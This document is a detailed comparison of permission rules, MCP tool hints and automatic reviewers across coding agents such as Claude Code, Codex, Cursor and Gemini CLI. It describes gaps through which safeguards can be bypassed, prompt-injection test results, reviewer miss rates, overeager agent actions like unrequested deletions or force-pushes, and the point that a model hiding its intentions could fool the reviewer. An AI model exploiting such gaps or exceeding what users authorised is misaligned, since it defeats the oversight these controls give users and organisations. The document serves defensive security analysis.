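A user can't deny all of a server's tools and then make an exception for one. If a user denies `mcp__tracker__*` and allows `mcp__tracker__search_issues`, Claude Code still blocks the search because it checks the deny rule first. To permit only searches, the user has to either deny the other tools individually or allow the search and choose a mode that blocks everything else.

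A deny rule that names a whole tool removes it from the list the model receives. If a rule denies `delete_project`, Claude can't attempt to call it, however persuasive a malicious issue may be.

The rules match tools by name, so hints don't affect them, and arguments mostly don't either. For its built-in web tool, Claude Code accepts rules limited to a single domain, but it skips any MCP rule in a settings file that has a condition in parentheses. A user can pass a deny rule for a particular argument value when starting Claude Code. For anything more elaborate, such as allowing `send_email` only within the company, the user has to write a hook, which is a script that Claude Code runs before each call. The hook can approve or block the call, but even if it approves, Claude Code still applies any matching deny or ask rule.

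#### Saved approvals

Users can create allow rules from the approval prompt by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code saves permanent approvals in a settings file for the repository, so they apply to later sessions there. A saved rule covers only what the option named, so choosing not to be asked again about `add_comment` doesn't approve `delete_project`.

A server can announce a changed tool list during a session, and Claude Code then fetches the new version. Since an approval rule contains only names, it would presumably still match if the server had changed `add_comment` from additive to destructive. Codex's session approvals have the same weakness, but ChatGPT's frozen snapshots for workspaces don't.

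#### Rules from employers, projects and add-ons

Rules can come from the user, a project's files or an employer's managed settings. A deny rule from any of these overrides an allow rule from any other. Claude Code applies a project's allow rules only after the user accepts a dialog that lists them, because a stranger could otherwise use a repository's rules to approve dangerous calls. It applies the project's deny and ask rules without that step, since they can only add restrictions.

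In an interactive session, Claude Code also asks before using an MCP server included in a project's files. It can't ask in a scripted run with `claude -p`, and Anthropic says it then loads the server without approval. Loading a server doesn't approve its tools, but it's still safer to exclude the project's settings when running such scripts in unfamiliar repositories.

The rules have had two exceptions. According to Anthropic's changelog, version 2.1.74 fixed a fault that had let users' own allow rules, and the tool lists in skills (reusable sets of instructions for Claude), bypass ask rules set by an employer. The version number places the fix before mid-April 2026. The other exception is deliberate and lets a "mod", an add-on that can take part in permission decisions, approve a call that a deny rule blocks. By default, mods can't do this on a machine with managed settings or in a session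 signed in with a Team or Enterprise account, but people who use Claude Code privately don't have that protection.

### What happens when no rule matches

If no rule covers a call, the permission mode determines what Claude Code does. Anthropic documents six modes, mostly in terms of file edits and shell commands. The table gives each mode's apparent result for an ordinary MCP call.

| Mode | An MCP call that no rule covers |
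|---|---|
| Manual (`default` in settings files) | Claude Code asks |
| `acceptEdits` | Claude Code asks, because the mode approves only file edits and some file commands |
| `plan` | Not fully documented for MCP tools |
| `auto` | A second model decides, with a possible exception for read-only calls |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | The call runs |

From version 2.1.283 on, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting overrides this. Earlier versions did this only on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Many users who have never changed a setting will therefore see few routine prompts. An explicit ask rule still triggers a prompt, so the `delete_project` rule in the example above works in auto mode. It also works in `bypassPermissions`, where allow rules have no effect because the mode already lets nearly everything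 run.

From version 2.1.302, scripted runs with `claude -p` start in Manual mode if the user hasn't chosen another mode, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval. Codex users had a similar problem in headless runs. In Claude Code, someone writing a script can avoid it by adding an allow rule for each tool the script needs.

#### Plan mode

In plan mode, Claude researches a task and proposes changes without making them. This restriction used to depend largely on the model following instructions. When Ronacher (2025) examined the mode in December 2025, Claude Code repeatedly reminded the model that it was in read-only mode but still gave it the built-in tools for writing files.

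Anthropic now says that Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan, unless the user has made `bypassPermissions` available in a terminal session. In that case, Claude is still told not to edit anything, but any edit it attempts runs without a prompt.

Anthropic's description of plan mode covers file edits and shell commands but not MCP tools. During planning, a hook can't approve a call that isn't read-only, so Claude Code must have some way of telling which calls are read-only. Anthropic doesn't say whether `readOnlyHint` decides this for an MCP tool. It is also unclear whether an existing allow rule for `add_comment` would let Claude post comments while planning. A user can prevent this by adding a deny rule.

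### What the hints do in Claude Code

In its advice to server authors, Anthropic lists two effects of `readOnlyHint`. Claude Code can run calls to tools marked read-only in parallel, as Codex does. It can also repeat such a call if the connection closes before the server answers. The list doesn't include any effect on permission prompts.

`idempotentHint` allows the same kind of repeat for tools that change something. Suppose the connection drops while Claude is setting an issue's status to "closed", and Claude Code can't tell whether the server made the change. If the author has set `idempotentHint: true`, Claude Code can resend the call once on a new connection, because closing the issue twice has the same result as closing it once. Claude Code does this for connectors and servers it reaches over HTTP. In October 2026, Nuri had found no host that acted on this hint by default, so either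 Claude Code was an exception or Anthropic added the feature later.

If a developer wrongly set `idempotentHint: true` on `send_email`, the recipient might get the same message twice after a dropped connection.

In other documents, Anthropic treats hints and approval separately. The Agent SDK is a library for building agents on top of Claude Code. In its guide to custom tools, Anthropic recommends `readOnlyHint` for parallel calls and a separate list of allowed tools for advance approval. Anthropic also states in the library's Python reference that "Clients shouldn't rely on the hints for security decisions." This is hard to reconcile with the connector criteria, under which hints determine permissions in the Claude apps. The two documents cover different products, and Anthropic seems to have chosen a different rule for each.

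The changelog contains weaker evidence that read-only MCP tools still cause prompts. In April 2026, Anthropic added the `/less-permission-prompts` command in version 2.1.111. It searches past sessions for common read-only shell commands and MCP calls and suggests allow rules for them. Users would hardly need the MCP suggestions if Claude Code already ran every tool with `readOnlyHint: true` without asking, although some of the calls may have been to servers that don't provide hints.

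Auto mode may be an exception. Claude Code approves "read-only actions" automatically, without consulting the second model. Anthropic gives file reads and searches as examples but doesn't say whether the term includes an MCP tool that its server marks as read-only. Claude Code already uses that hint to decide which calls can run in parallel, so it could easily use it here too. If it does, the hint lets `search_issues` skip the second model's review in the mode most people now start in.

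According to ClaudeLog, an independent site that copies the release notes, Claude Code has displayed tool annotations, including the hints, since mid-2025 in the `/mcp` view, where users manage their servers.

### A label that can only add prompts

`destructiveHint: true` has no documented effect on approval in Claude Code. A server author who wants users to confirm every deletion has to add a separate field that Anthropic invented for the purpose:

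```json
{
  "name": "delete_project",
  "annotations": { "destructiveHint": true },
  "_meta": { "anthropic/requiresUserInteraction": true }
}
```

Claude Code then asks the user before every call, even in auto mode and `bypassPermissions`. It ignores allow rules for the tool and doesn't offer to remember the answer. In `dontAsk` mode, where it can't show a prompt, it refuses the call. On a phone or in another application that normally lets users approve a call with one tap, it shows the full prompt instead. According to Anthropic, the field also applies to agents built with the SDK, which have to pass the question to their own approval function.

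The field addresses Spahr-Summers's doubt about labels that a host can't trust, because it can only add a prompt. Claude Code can therefore safely obey it from any server. If a malicious server leaves the field out, Claude Code treats its tools like any others. However, the field is Anthropic's own and not one of the protocol's hints, so an author can't expect other hosts to recognise it.

Anthropic suggests it for tools where the approval itself matters, such as granting someone access to an account. It would also suit `delete_project`. It would be a poor choice for `add_comment`, because the user couldn't turn the prompts off.

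### When connector settings don't reach Claude Code

People who sign in to Claude Code with a Claude subscription can use their connectors there. Their connector settings may also apply, depending on who chose those settings and where the session runs.

If an organisation has set a connector tool to require approval, Claude Code normally asks before every call and tells the user that the organisation requires it. No allow rule or permission mode removes that prompt, and `dontAsk` mode refuses the call. If the organisation has blocked the tool, Claude never sees it.

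According to Anthropic's documentation, an organisation's approval requirement doesn't apply to Claude Code sessions that the desktop app runs locally or on another machine over SSH. Ordinary permission rules apply instead, so an employee's allow rule for `send_email` could let Claude send messages that the organisation wanted someone to approve. Blocked tools stay blocked because the desktop app removes them before it passes the connector to Claude Code. An organisation that can't accept unapproved calls from these sessions has to block the tool, which also removes it from ordinary Claude chats.

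Employees may also be able to get around the restriction by adding the tracker's server directly to Claude Code. A server added by its address takes precedence over a connector with the same address. Anthropic describes the organisation's tool settings only for connectors, so they probably don't apply to the directly added server. Managed settings can limit which servers employees may add.

#### The report about "Needs approval" in auto mode

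Hartherz (2026) warns in *Claude*, a how-to note posted on makandra's developer site on 27 July, that tools set to "Needs approval" count as allowed in auto mode, and that Claude Code in the terminal doesn't read connector settings at all. Both statements appear to contradict Anthropic, which says that Claude Code reads an organisation's settings when it starts and asks the user even in auto mode.

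The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. Hartherz describes settings a user changes under a personal profile, whereas Anthropic's promise concerns settings an organisation makes. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code doesn't mention a user's personal connector settings, so Claude Code quite possibly never receives them. A call to a tool set to "Needs approval" would then go to auto mode's second model like any other call without a rule, and the user would see no prompt unless something else required one. The desktop gap would produce the same result even for an organisation's settings.

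"Allowed" is still slightly too strong, because the second model can block the call. Hartherz doesn't give a version number or describe a test, and Anthropic may have changed this behaviour since July.

The note recommends setting a connector's write and delete tools to "Blocked". That works in the Claude apps, but if Hartherz is right about the terminal, a personal block doesn't protect the user there. A deny rule in Claude Code does block the tools in the terminal. Connector tool names start with `mcp__claude_ai_` and then the connector's name, so a user could block changes to Linear, a project tracker, by denying the `mcp__claude_ai_Linear__` tools that make them.

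### The seven sample tools in Claude's apps and Claude Code

The table applies when nobody has changed a connector setting, written a rule or saved an approval. Its entries for the Claude apps follow Anthropic's criteria for connector authors, assuming these describe the initial settings.

| Tool | Claude apps | Claude Code, Manual mode | Claude Code, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_issues` | Probably runs | Asks | Runs or goes to the second model |
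| `fetch_page` | Probably runs | Asks | Runs or goes to the second model |
| `add_comment` | Probably asks | Asks | Second model decides |
| `send_email` | Probably asks | Asks | Second model decides |
| `delete_project` | Asks | Asks | Second model decides |
| `sync_data` | Unclear | Asks | Second model decides |
| `purge_cache` | Unclear | Asks | Runs or goes to the second model |

In Manual mode, Claude asks about all seven tools, so this is the strictest starting point of the hosts so far, apart from settings such as ChatGPT's "Always ask". Allow rules also matter most in this mode. With one rule for `search_issues` and another for `add_comment`, the user could have Claude tidy the tracker without interruption until it tried to delete the project.

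Anthropic's sentence leaves unclear whether the Claude apps would prompt for `purge_cache`, which is labelled both read-only and destructive. Read-only tools can run without confirmation, but destructive tools always trigger a prompt. The word "always" slightly favours a prompt. In Claude Code's auto mode, the contradictory labels matter only if `readOnlyHint` counts as proof that an action is read-only.

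In Claude Code, `fetch_page` is harder to control than the built-in web tool, which does the same job. A user can limit the built-in tool to `example.com` with a rule in a settings file, but an allow rule for `fetch_page` covers every address. Denying the built-in tool doesn't block `fetch_page`, because the two have different names. Anyone who wants to limit which sites Claude can contact has to set rules for both tools.

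## Cursor, Cline, Gemini CLI, Goose and Antigravity: user lists compared with server hints

Of these five coding agents, only Gemini CLI is documented to use hints when deciding whether to ask the user, and this mostly depends on a rule the user writes. Cursor and Cline check whether the user has put the tool's name on a list, much as Claude Code does. Goose runs every tool without asking unless the user selects a stricter mode, in which a language model judges whether a tool reads or writes. Antigravity had no approval step for MCP tools when Google released it in 2025, but by spring 2026 users were complaining about prompts they couldn't turn off.

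| Host | First call to an MCP tool | Hints in the approval rule | What the user can approve in advance | How long that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Asks in Allowlist mode | None documented | One tool, a name pattern, a server or everything | Until the user removes the entry |
| Cline | Asks | None documented | Named tools, plus a general switch for MCP | Until the user removes the entry |
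| Gemini CLI | Probably asks | User rules can match hints | Tools by name, server, hint or argument | Later sessions too, depending on the mode |
| Goose | Runs | None documented | One tool at a time | Until the user changes the setting |
| Antigravity | Asks | None documented | Unclear for MCP tools | Unclear |

"None documented" doesn't prove that a host ignores the hints, only that a server author has no published rule to rely on.

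### Cursor and Cline match tools by name

Cursor is a code editor derived from VS Code. In its Allowlist mode, it asks before any MCP call that the user's list doesn't cover. Cursor's *permissions.json reference* gives each entry the form `server:tool`, so if the user lists only `tracker:search_issues`, searches run without a prompt but Cursor still asks before running `delete_project`. As in Codex, the server's name comes from the user's configuration.

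An asterisk makes an entry broader. `tracker:*` covers every tool on the `tracker` server, `tracker:list_*` covers those whose names start with `list_`, and `*:search` covers a tool called `search` on any server, including servers the user installs later. The file has no list of exceptions, so a user can't approve `tracker:*` but exclude `delete_project`. Cursor's command-line version has separate rules that can do this, because deny rules take precedence over allow rules.

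If a project contains its own `permissions.json`, Cursor adds those entries to the user's. This lets teams share a list, but it also lets a stranger's repository add entries. Claude Code shows a project's allow rules in a dialog before applying them. Cursor's reference mentions no such step, so users may want to read the file before opening an unfamiliar project. If a company's administrators control the run mode, neither the project's entries nor the user's have any effect. Cursor describes the lists as a best-effort convenience, not a security guarantee.

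Cline, an open-source agent that runs inside a code editor, keeps its list in the server's configuration:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "tracker": {
      "command": "tracker-server",
      "args": [],
      "disabled": false,
      "autoApprove": ["search_issues"]
    }
  }
}
```

Cline also has a general switch called "Use MCP servers". Its *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode* page advises leaving the switch off until the user has a specific reason to turn it on, and describes it as allowing MCP tools and resources, which could mean all of them. But a Japanese user guide, *ClineでMCPサーバのアクションをauto-approveする* (2025), treats the switch and the tool's own approval as two required steps. If the guide is right, turning on the switch with an empty list approves nothing. Anyone with a dangerous tool connected should test this with a harmless one first.

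Cline has the model mark each terminal command as safe or as needing approval. Its documentation describes nothing similar for MCP tools, so users have to decide which ones to approve. All 14 tools in Ctxo, a server for analysing code, have `readOnlyHint: true`. Ctxo's Cline guide gives this as the reason they are safe to approve, but users still have to enter the tool names themselves. Triton AI's *Cline*, a setup guide from the University of California, San Diego, starts users with an empty list of approved tools for a server that connects to Jira and Confluence.

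### Listed tools that still caused prompts

Cursor's users have repeatedly reported that it asked about tools they had already approved. According to the reply in *Allowlist not allowlisting*, which concerns a version from February 2026, this is a known issue, and clicking "Allowlist" did not save the permission for several users. In July, *`permissions.json` MCP wildcard allowlist entries are not honoured, while exact entries execute* reported that entries with an asterisk had no effect, although exact entries in the same file worked. The reporter suspected that something had become stuck in that one installation.

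Matching by name also fails if the host uses two versions of the name. The user in *MCP Allowlist not working* had listed a Google Sheets server's tools under the server's full name, but Cursor left that name out when calling them. The entry didn't match, so Cursor prompted the user on every call.

The best-documented case, *Mcp(...) allowlist entries are written but never matched*, had a different cause. A user of the command-line version showed that an entry for `git` worked, while an entry for a Jira tool in the same list did not. Each new approval rewrote the configuration file without changing its contents, so Cursor was saving an approval that it already had but never used. According to the reply, the user's company managed its MCP settings centrally. Cursor then takes MCP approvals from the team's settings and ignores personal ones, though it still applies personal approvals for terminal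 commands. To fix the problem, an administrator had to give the server the same name in the team's settings as in the user's file. The respondent agreed that Cursor shouldn't offer an "AllowList" option that can't take effect.

These faults all caused extra prompts, not unapproved calls. They can still make users less safe, because the quickest fix is to turn off all of Cursor's approval prompts. The Jira user found no configuration that worked except "Run Everything", and the reply suggested the equivalent setting as a temporary workaround but warned that it was broad.

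Some attempts to pre-approve tools fail because users confuse one host's settings with another's. In October 2025, the user in *Atlassian MCP autoApprove* had put `autoApprove: true` in Cursor's server configuration but still got a dialog with the choices "Skip", "Add to Allowlist" and "Run". Cursor doesn't support that field and gave no warning about it. Server configurations look almost identical across hosts, but each host records approvals in its own way.

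VS Code's dialog lets users limit an approval to a session or workspace. According to a reply in *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls*, Cursor's dialog doesn't offer these options.

### Gemini CLI lets users write rules about hints

Gemini CLI is Google's command-line agent. Google replaced it with Antigravity CLI for unpaid and Google One users on 18 June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini CLI planning tools*. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reports that companies with Gemini Code Assist Standard or Enterprise licences and people with paid API keys keep access.

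Google's *Policy engine* describes rules that combine conditions with a decision to allow a call, deny it or ask the user. The conditions can include the tool's name, its server, its arguments and its hints. A user who trusts the tracker's labels could write:

```toml
# Run the tracker's read-only tools without asking
[[rule]]
mcpName = "tracker"
toolName = "*"
toolAnnotations = { readOnlyHint = true }
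decision = "allow"
priority = 100

# Ask before any other MCP tool
[[rule]]
mcpName = "*"
toolName = "*"
decision = "ask_user"
priority = 10
modes = ["default", "autoEdit"]
```

`search_issues` now runs without a prompt, while `add_comment` and `delete_project` each trigger one. The first rule applies only to the tracker, so read-only labels from an unknown server have no effect. No host covered so far documents a closer match to the specification's rule on untrusted servers. Google's own example is less strict because it sets `mcpName = "*"`, which accepts the read-only label from every server, though only in Plan Mode.

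A rule matches only if the tool's annotations contain every value the rule lists, and Google doesn't describe any step that fills in missing hints. A rule that denies tools with `destructiveHint = true` would therefore miss an unlabelled `delete_project` tool. It is safer to use hints only in rules that allow calls, with a general rule that prompts the user about everything else, as above. If the tracker also offered `purge_cache`, with its contradictory labels, the first rule would let it run. A third rule with a priority of 200 could prevent this by prompting the user about any tool labelled destructive.

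When several rules match, the one with the highest final priority decides the outcome:

*final priority = tier + priority / 1000*

Built-in rules are in tier 1, users' rules in tier 4 and administrators' rules in tier 5. The two rules above have final priorities of 4.1 and 4.01. A rule's own priority can't exceed 999, so built-in rules reach at most 1.999 and users' rules always override them. This includes the built-in rule that allows everything in "yolo" mode, so a user who added `"yolo"` to the second rule's modes should still see prompts there. Tier 3, for rules in a project's files, is switched off, so a downloaded repository can't include its own approvals as it can in Cursor.

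#### Plan Mode and saved approvals

In Plan Mode, Gemini CLI researches a task before changing anything. Google's *Plan Mode* includes read-only MCP tools among the few tools available there. Gemini CLI presumably recognises them by `readOnlyHint`, since Google's example for approving them matches that hint, but by default it still asks the user before each call. Google doesn't give a separate default for MCP tools in the ordinary mode. Gemini CLI probably asks about read-only tools there too, since Plan Mode is its strictest mode.

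If the user chooses "Allow for all future sessions" in Plan Mode, the approval applies in every mode, on the reasoning that the user has chosen to trust the tool generally. An approval saved in the ordinary mode also applies in more permissive modes, but not in Plan Mode.

In a headless run, Gemini CLI treats "ask the user" as a refusal, much as Claude Code does in Manual mode. But if the run starts in Plan Mode, Gemini CLI approves its own exit from planning and then switches to "yolo" mode to carry out the plan. `delete_project` could then run without anyone's approval, even if the user chose Plan Mode as a precaution. A user rule that denies the tool should prevent this.

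### Goose has a model sort the tools

Goose, an open-source agent that began at the payments company Block, has four permission modes. It starts in autonomous mode, so the first call to any MCP tool runs without a prompt, whether it searches the tracker or deletes a project. Of the five hosts, Goose has the least cautious documented default.

Goose's documentation contradicts itself about the manual mode. Its table of modes says that Goose asks before using any tool, but a later passage says that in both the manual and the "smart" mode, Goose asks only about tools it classifies as "write" tools. Goose makes a best effort to tell reads from writes, and the result is "interpreted by your LLM provider", so the user's chosen language model classifies the tools. Goose might also check `readOnlyHint` before it uses the model, but its documentation doesn't mention hints.

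A model can classify a tool such as `sync_data`, whose author supplied no hints. But if it judges the tool by its name and description, the result still depends on the server, which supplies both. A dishonest author can describe a deletion as a search as easily as give it a false hint. The result may also change when the user switches models, whereas a hint's value stays the same.

Users can correct the sorting one tool at a time. Goose's *Managing Tool Permissions* lists the settings "Always Allow", "Ask Before" and "Never Allow", which override the mode. According to Goose's documentation, they are available in the manual and smart modes, so someone who stays with the default mode may have to change modes before restricting `delete_project`.

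Different rules apply when Goose uses Claude Code to do the work. In manual mode, Claude Code detects sensitive operations, and Goose only displays the prompt and returns the user's answer.

### Antigravity went from no prompts to prompts that users couldn't turn off

About a week after Google released Antigravity, its code editor for AI agents, Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reported that the editor had no approval step for MCP calls. Users could disable individual tools but had no safe way to keep a dangerous one enabled. The article suggested running read-only tools automatically and asking the user before running tools marked destructive or open-world.

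Google must have added an approval step within months, because users began reporting problems with it. In *MCP tool execution skips the approval prompt and hangs indefinitely*, posted on or before 14 April 2026, a user asked Antigravity to list projects through a Firebase server. No prompt appeared, and the editor showed a loading symbol until the user cancelled. A second user had the same problem. The thread contains no reply from Google.

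The fault was probably in how the editor displayed approvals, not in how it handled MCP. In *Permission Implicit Coverage (write_file overriding explicit read_file) & Endless Spinning UI Bug*, users describe the same missing buttons when the agent edited its own plan or, in a version from 12 May, searched files outside the project. In the Firebase case, Antigravity at least didn't run the call while it waited for an approval the user couldn't give.

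The other complaint was about too many prompts. The user in *How to auto-approve specific local MCP tools (bypass "Accept" prompt) in Antigravity?*, posted by 2 May 2026, had a server that logged the agent's work through a tool called `log_interaction`. Antigravity asked for approval every time. The user added `"alwaysAllow": ["log_interaction"]` to the server's configuration, following Cline and a similar agent called Roo, but Antigravity still asked. Google hadn't replied in this thread either. Antigravity most likely doesn't recognise the field, just as Cursor doesn't recognise `autoApprove`.

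Antigravity has "Always Allow" and "Always Ask" lists, with entries such as `read_file(/path)`. In *AntiGravity AllowList doesn't work*, someone using version 2.2.1 reports that the editor asked before every `dotnet` command although `dotnet` was on the allow list. One person who replied couldn't reproduce the fault, and another user's list worked. Google's *Antigravity CLI Changelog* lists a related fix in the command-line version. Saved rules had treated characters such as `$` and `.` as pattern symbols, so a rule containing one could fail to match the command it came from, and Antigravity would keep asking the user. That bug can't explain the `dotnet` prompts, since `dotnet` contains no such character.

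The changelog describes a command for editing permission rules but no rule that matches hints. Administrators have no such rule either. According to Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings*, they can list the MCP servers that employees may use, but not individual tools. They can also lock the command that starts a local server, so that an employee can't run a different program under an approved name.

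### What a list of names protects and what it misses

Users choose which tools to put on a list, whereas a host that uses hints acts on the server author's description of each tool. The table compares three ways of approving the tracker's searches, assuming the host prompts the user about everything else.

| What the server does | List with `tracker:search_issues` | List with `tracker:*` | Rule for the tracker's read-only tools |
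|---|---|---|---|
| Marks `delete_project` as read-only | Still asks | Runs it | Runs it |
| Adds a tool without hints | Asks | Runs it | Asks |
| Adds a tool marked read-only | Asks | Runs it | Runs it |
| Renames `search_issues` | Asks again | Runs it | Runs it |
| Changes `search_issues` to `readOnlyHint: false` | Runs it | Runs it | Asks |
| Makes `search_issues` delete data, with the same name and hints | Runs it | Runs it | Runs it |

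Listing a tool by its exact name gives the most protection in the first four rows but none in the fifth, where an honest author has announced that the tool now changes data and the host runs it anyway. Listing a whole server gives no protection in any row, because the entry expresses trust in the server, not in a particular tool. Patterns such as `list_*` fall in between. The server's author chooses the tool names, so a name pattern works like a hint with no agreed definition.

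None of the three handles the case in the last row, and neither do ChatGPT's frozen snapshots. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* warns that an agent's behaviour can change significantly when a server's provider adds functionality. It recommends a policy in the cloud service's own access controls that keeps MCP tools from changing important resources, even if the host never asks the user.

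Lists of tool names also don't account for arguments, so a listed `send_email` can write to anyone. Of the five applications, only Gemini CLI has rules that can test a call's arguments against a text pattern. A user could allow `send_email` only when the recipient's address is in the company's domain. The pattern has to include the recipient field, because Gemini CLI searches all the arguments at once and would otherwise accept a message to an outside address that mentions the domain elsewhere.

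A name that fails to match in a list of permitted tools only causes an extra prompt, but a failed match in a list of forbidden tools can be dangerous. Google warns Gemini CLI users not to put underscores in server names for this reason. Gemini CLI joins the server and tool names with underscores and later splits them at the first one, so it reads a server called `issue_tracker` as `issue`. A rule that forbids that server's tools can then fail without any message.

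Gemini CLI's users can also combine the two methods. A rule that requires the server `tracker`, the tool `search_issues` and `readOnlyHint = true` covers only the tool the user chose, and it stops matching if the server's author removes the hint. With this rule, Gemini CLI would ask the user in each of the first five rows.

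## Automatic reviewers that decide in the user's place

In Codex, Claude Code and VS Code's Copilot harness, an automatic reviewer, rather than the user, can decide whether to allow a tool call. In Codex, calls to tools labeled read-only usually aren't sent to the reviewer, and the reviewer receives the hints for the calls it does review. In Claude Code, calls to MCP tools labeled read-only probably still go to the reviewer, which apparently doesn't receive the hints. Microsoft hasn't documented either point for VS Code.

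A hint describes a tool in general, but the risk of a call depends on its arguments and on what the user asked for. If the user writes "delete the test project" and the model calls `delete_project` on that project, the call does what the user wanted. If the user had only written "tidy up the tracker", the same call would go beyond the request. If the model had picked the wrong project, the call would destroy live work. `destructiveHint: true` is accurate in all three cases. A reviewer that reads the conversation and the arguments at least has the information to tell them apart.

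### How carefully people read prompts

The makers also added reviewers because users approve almost every prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. The 97% is weak evidence that users are careless, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves an even larger share of the requests it reviews.

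An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Each tester worked on a coding task in a test environment, and during the task the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and let through only six that testers had refused.

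The testers weren't risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. But their refusal rate for dangerous commands fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Low stakes alone don't explain that decline, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that frequent prompts also make users grant overly broad permissions. Some Codex users switch to full access, and others write rules that allow far too much. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users had allowed every command starting with `python`, which permits almost anything a Python program can do. One user had permanently allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex without restrictions.

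Anthropic found the same habit among its users. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many of those rules covered a whole interpreter, such as `python`. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode. Neither company has published figures for MCP tools, where the nearest equivalent to such a broad rule is an entry that allows a whole server, such as Cursor's `tracker:*`.

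### Codex Auto-review, step by step

OpenAI added a reviewer to Codex as an experimental feature in March 2026 and released it as Auto-review in April. Users turn it on with `approvals_reviewer = "auto_review"`. The ChatGPT desktop app has the same option, which is listed on OpenAI's Chinese permissions page, *权限*, under a name that means "Approve for me".

Auto-review changes who answers an approval request. The sandbox and the rules for when a call needs approval stay the same. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the process, which for an MCP call works like this:

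1. Codex checks whether the call needs approval, using the tool's hints and its approval mode. If it doesn't, the call runs without review.
2. Codex starts the reviewer, which is itself a Codex agent, and gives it the exact request and a shortened transcript. The transcript contains the user's messages, the main agent's visible replies, and relevant tool calls and results, but no hidden reasoning.
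3. The reviewer assesses how risky the call is and how clearly the user authorised it. It can look up missing context but rarely does. In the experimental version, *Add guardian approval MVP*, OpenAI confined it to a read-only sandbox.
4. The reviewer applies a written policy. OpenAI says that low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy allows them. A high-risk action needs enough authorisation from the user and must not match a deny rule. The policy refuses critical-risk actions.

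The reviewer also checks other requests, including shell commands that need to leave the sandbox, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites in Codex's browser. The policy mainly addresses leaks of private data, searches for credentials, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions. Companies and individual users can adapt the policy.

Codex doesn't run a call unless the reviewer approves it, but it handles the other outcomes differently:

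| Outcome | What Codex does |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Gives the main agent the reason and tells it to find a materially safer approach or ask the user |
| Timeout | Tells the main agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe |
| Error or unreadable answer | Treats the call as refused |
| Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews of the same turn | Stops the agent's turn |

After the reviewer refuses an action, Codex also tells the main agent not to try to get the same result another way. For example, if the reviewer refuses to let the agent delete a project, the agent shouldn't try to delete the project's issues one by one.

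A user who disagrees can type `/approve` and select the refused action. Codex then permits one retry of exactly that action, but the reviewer checks the retry too. The reviewer takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. With an ordinary approval prompt, the user's decision to allow the action would have been final.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

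Trębacz and colleagues use an example of 10,000 actions to illustrate how Auto-review works inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Manual approval would have caused 720 interruptions, 240 times as many. OpenAI's general figure is about 200 times as many, and the ratio depends on the task and the sandbox's settings.

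The tests behind the release used several sets of material:

| Material | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox, from internal use in March 2026 | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, in which the agent goes further than the user asked | 90.3% refused |
| Synthetic prompt injections that try to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% refused |
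| The prompt-injection test with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% refused |
| MonitoringBench [Hard], counting a sequence as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it | 96.1% caught |

Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests in OpenAI's comparison that users had approved, so it rarely blocks actions that users want. This figure doesn't measure safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. OpenAI tested safety on invented cases because dangerous actions are too rare in its own traffic.

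These tests mainly concern sandbox escalations. Their results don't separate out MCP calls or compare the same call with different hints, so they don't show how often Auto-review would stop a mistaken `delete_project`. Including deletions and tampering lowers the prompt-injection score by nine percentage points, which is a reason for caution with tools like `delete_project`. According to OpenAI, the reviewer allowed the missed cases mostly because it judged them not serious enough to block, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed.

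Trębacz and colleagues also warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. Human and automated attackers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It can't reliably catch a model that hides its intentions, because the model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed.

This caution is compatible with the argument about broad permissions because the two concern different users. For someone who would otherwise use full access, with no check, every dangerous call that Auto-review stops is a gain. But a user who reads each prompt carefully would be replacing their own judgement with that of a model that missed about a tenth of the synthetic overeager actions.

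### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March. Anthropic first made it a default in August.

The reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, works in two stages. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If it blocks a call, a second stage considers the same material again, this time with written reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for an early version:

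| Material | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% of harmless calls blocked | 0.4% blocked |
| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate on real overeager actions comes from only about nine misses, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as authorising more than it did. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work.

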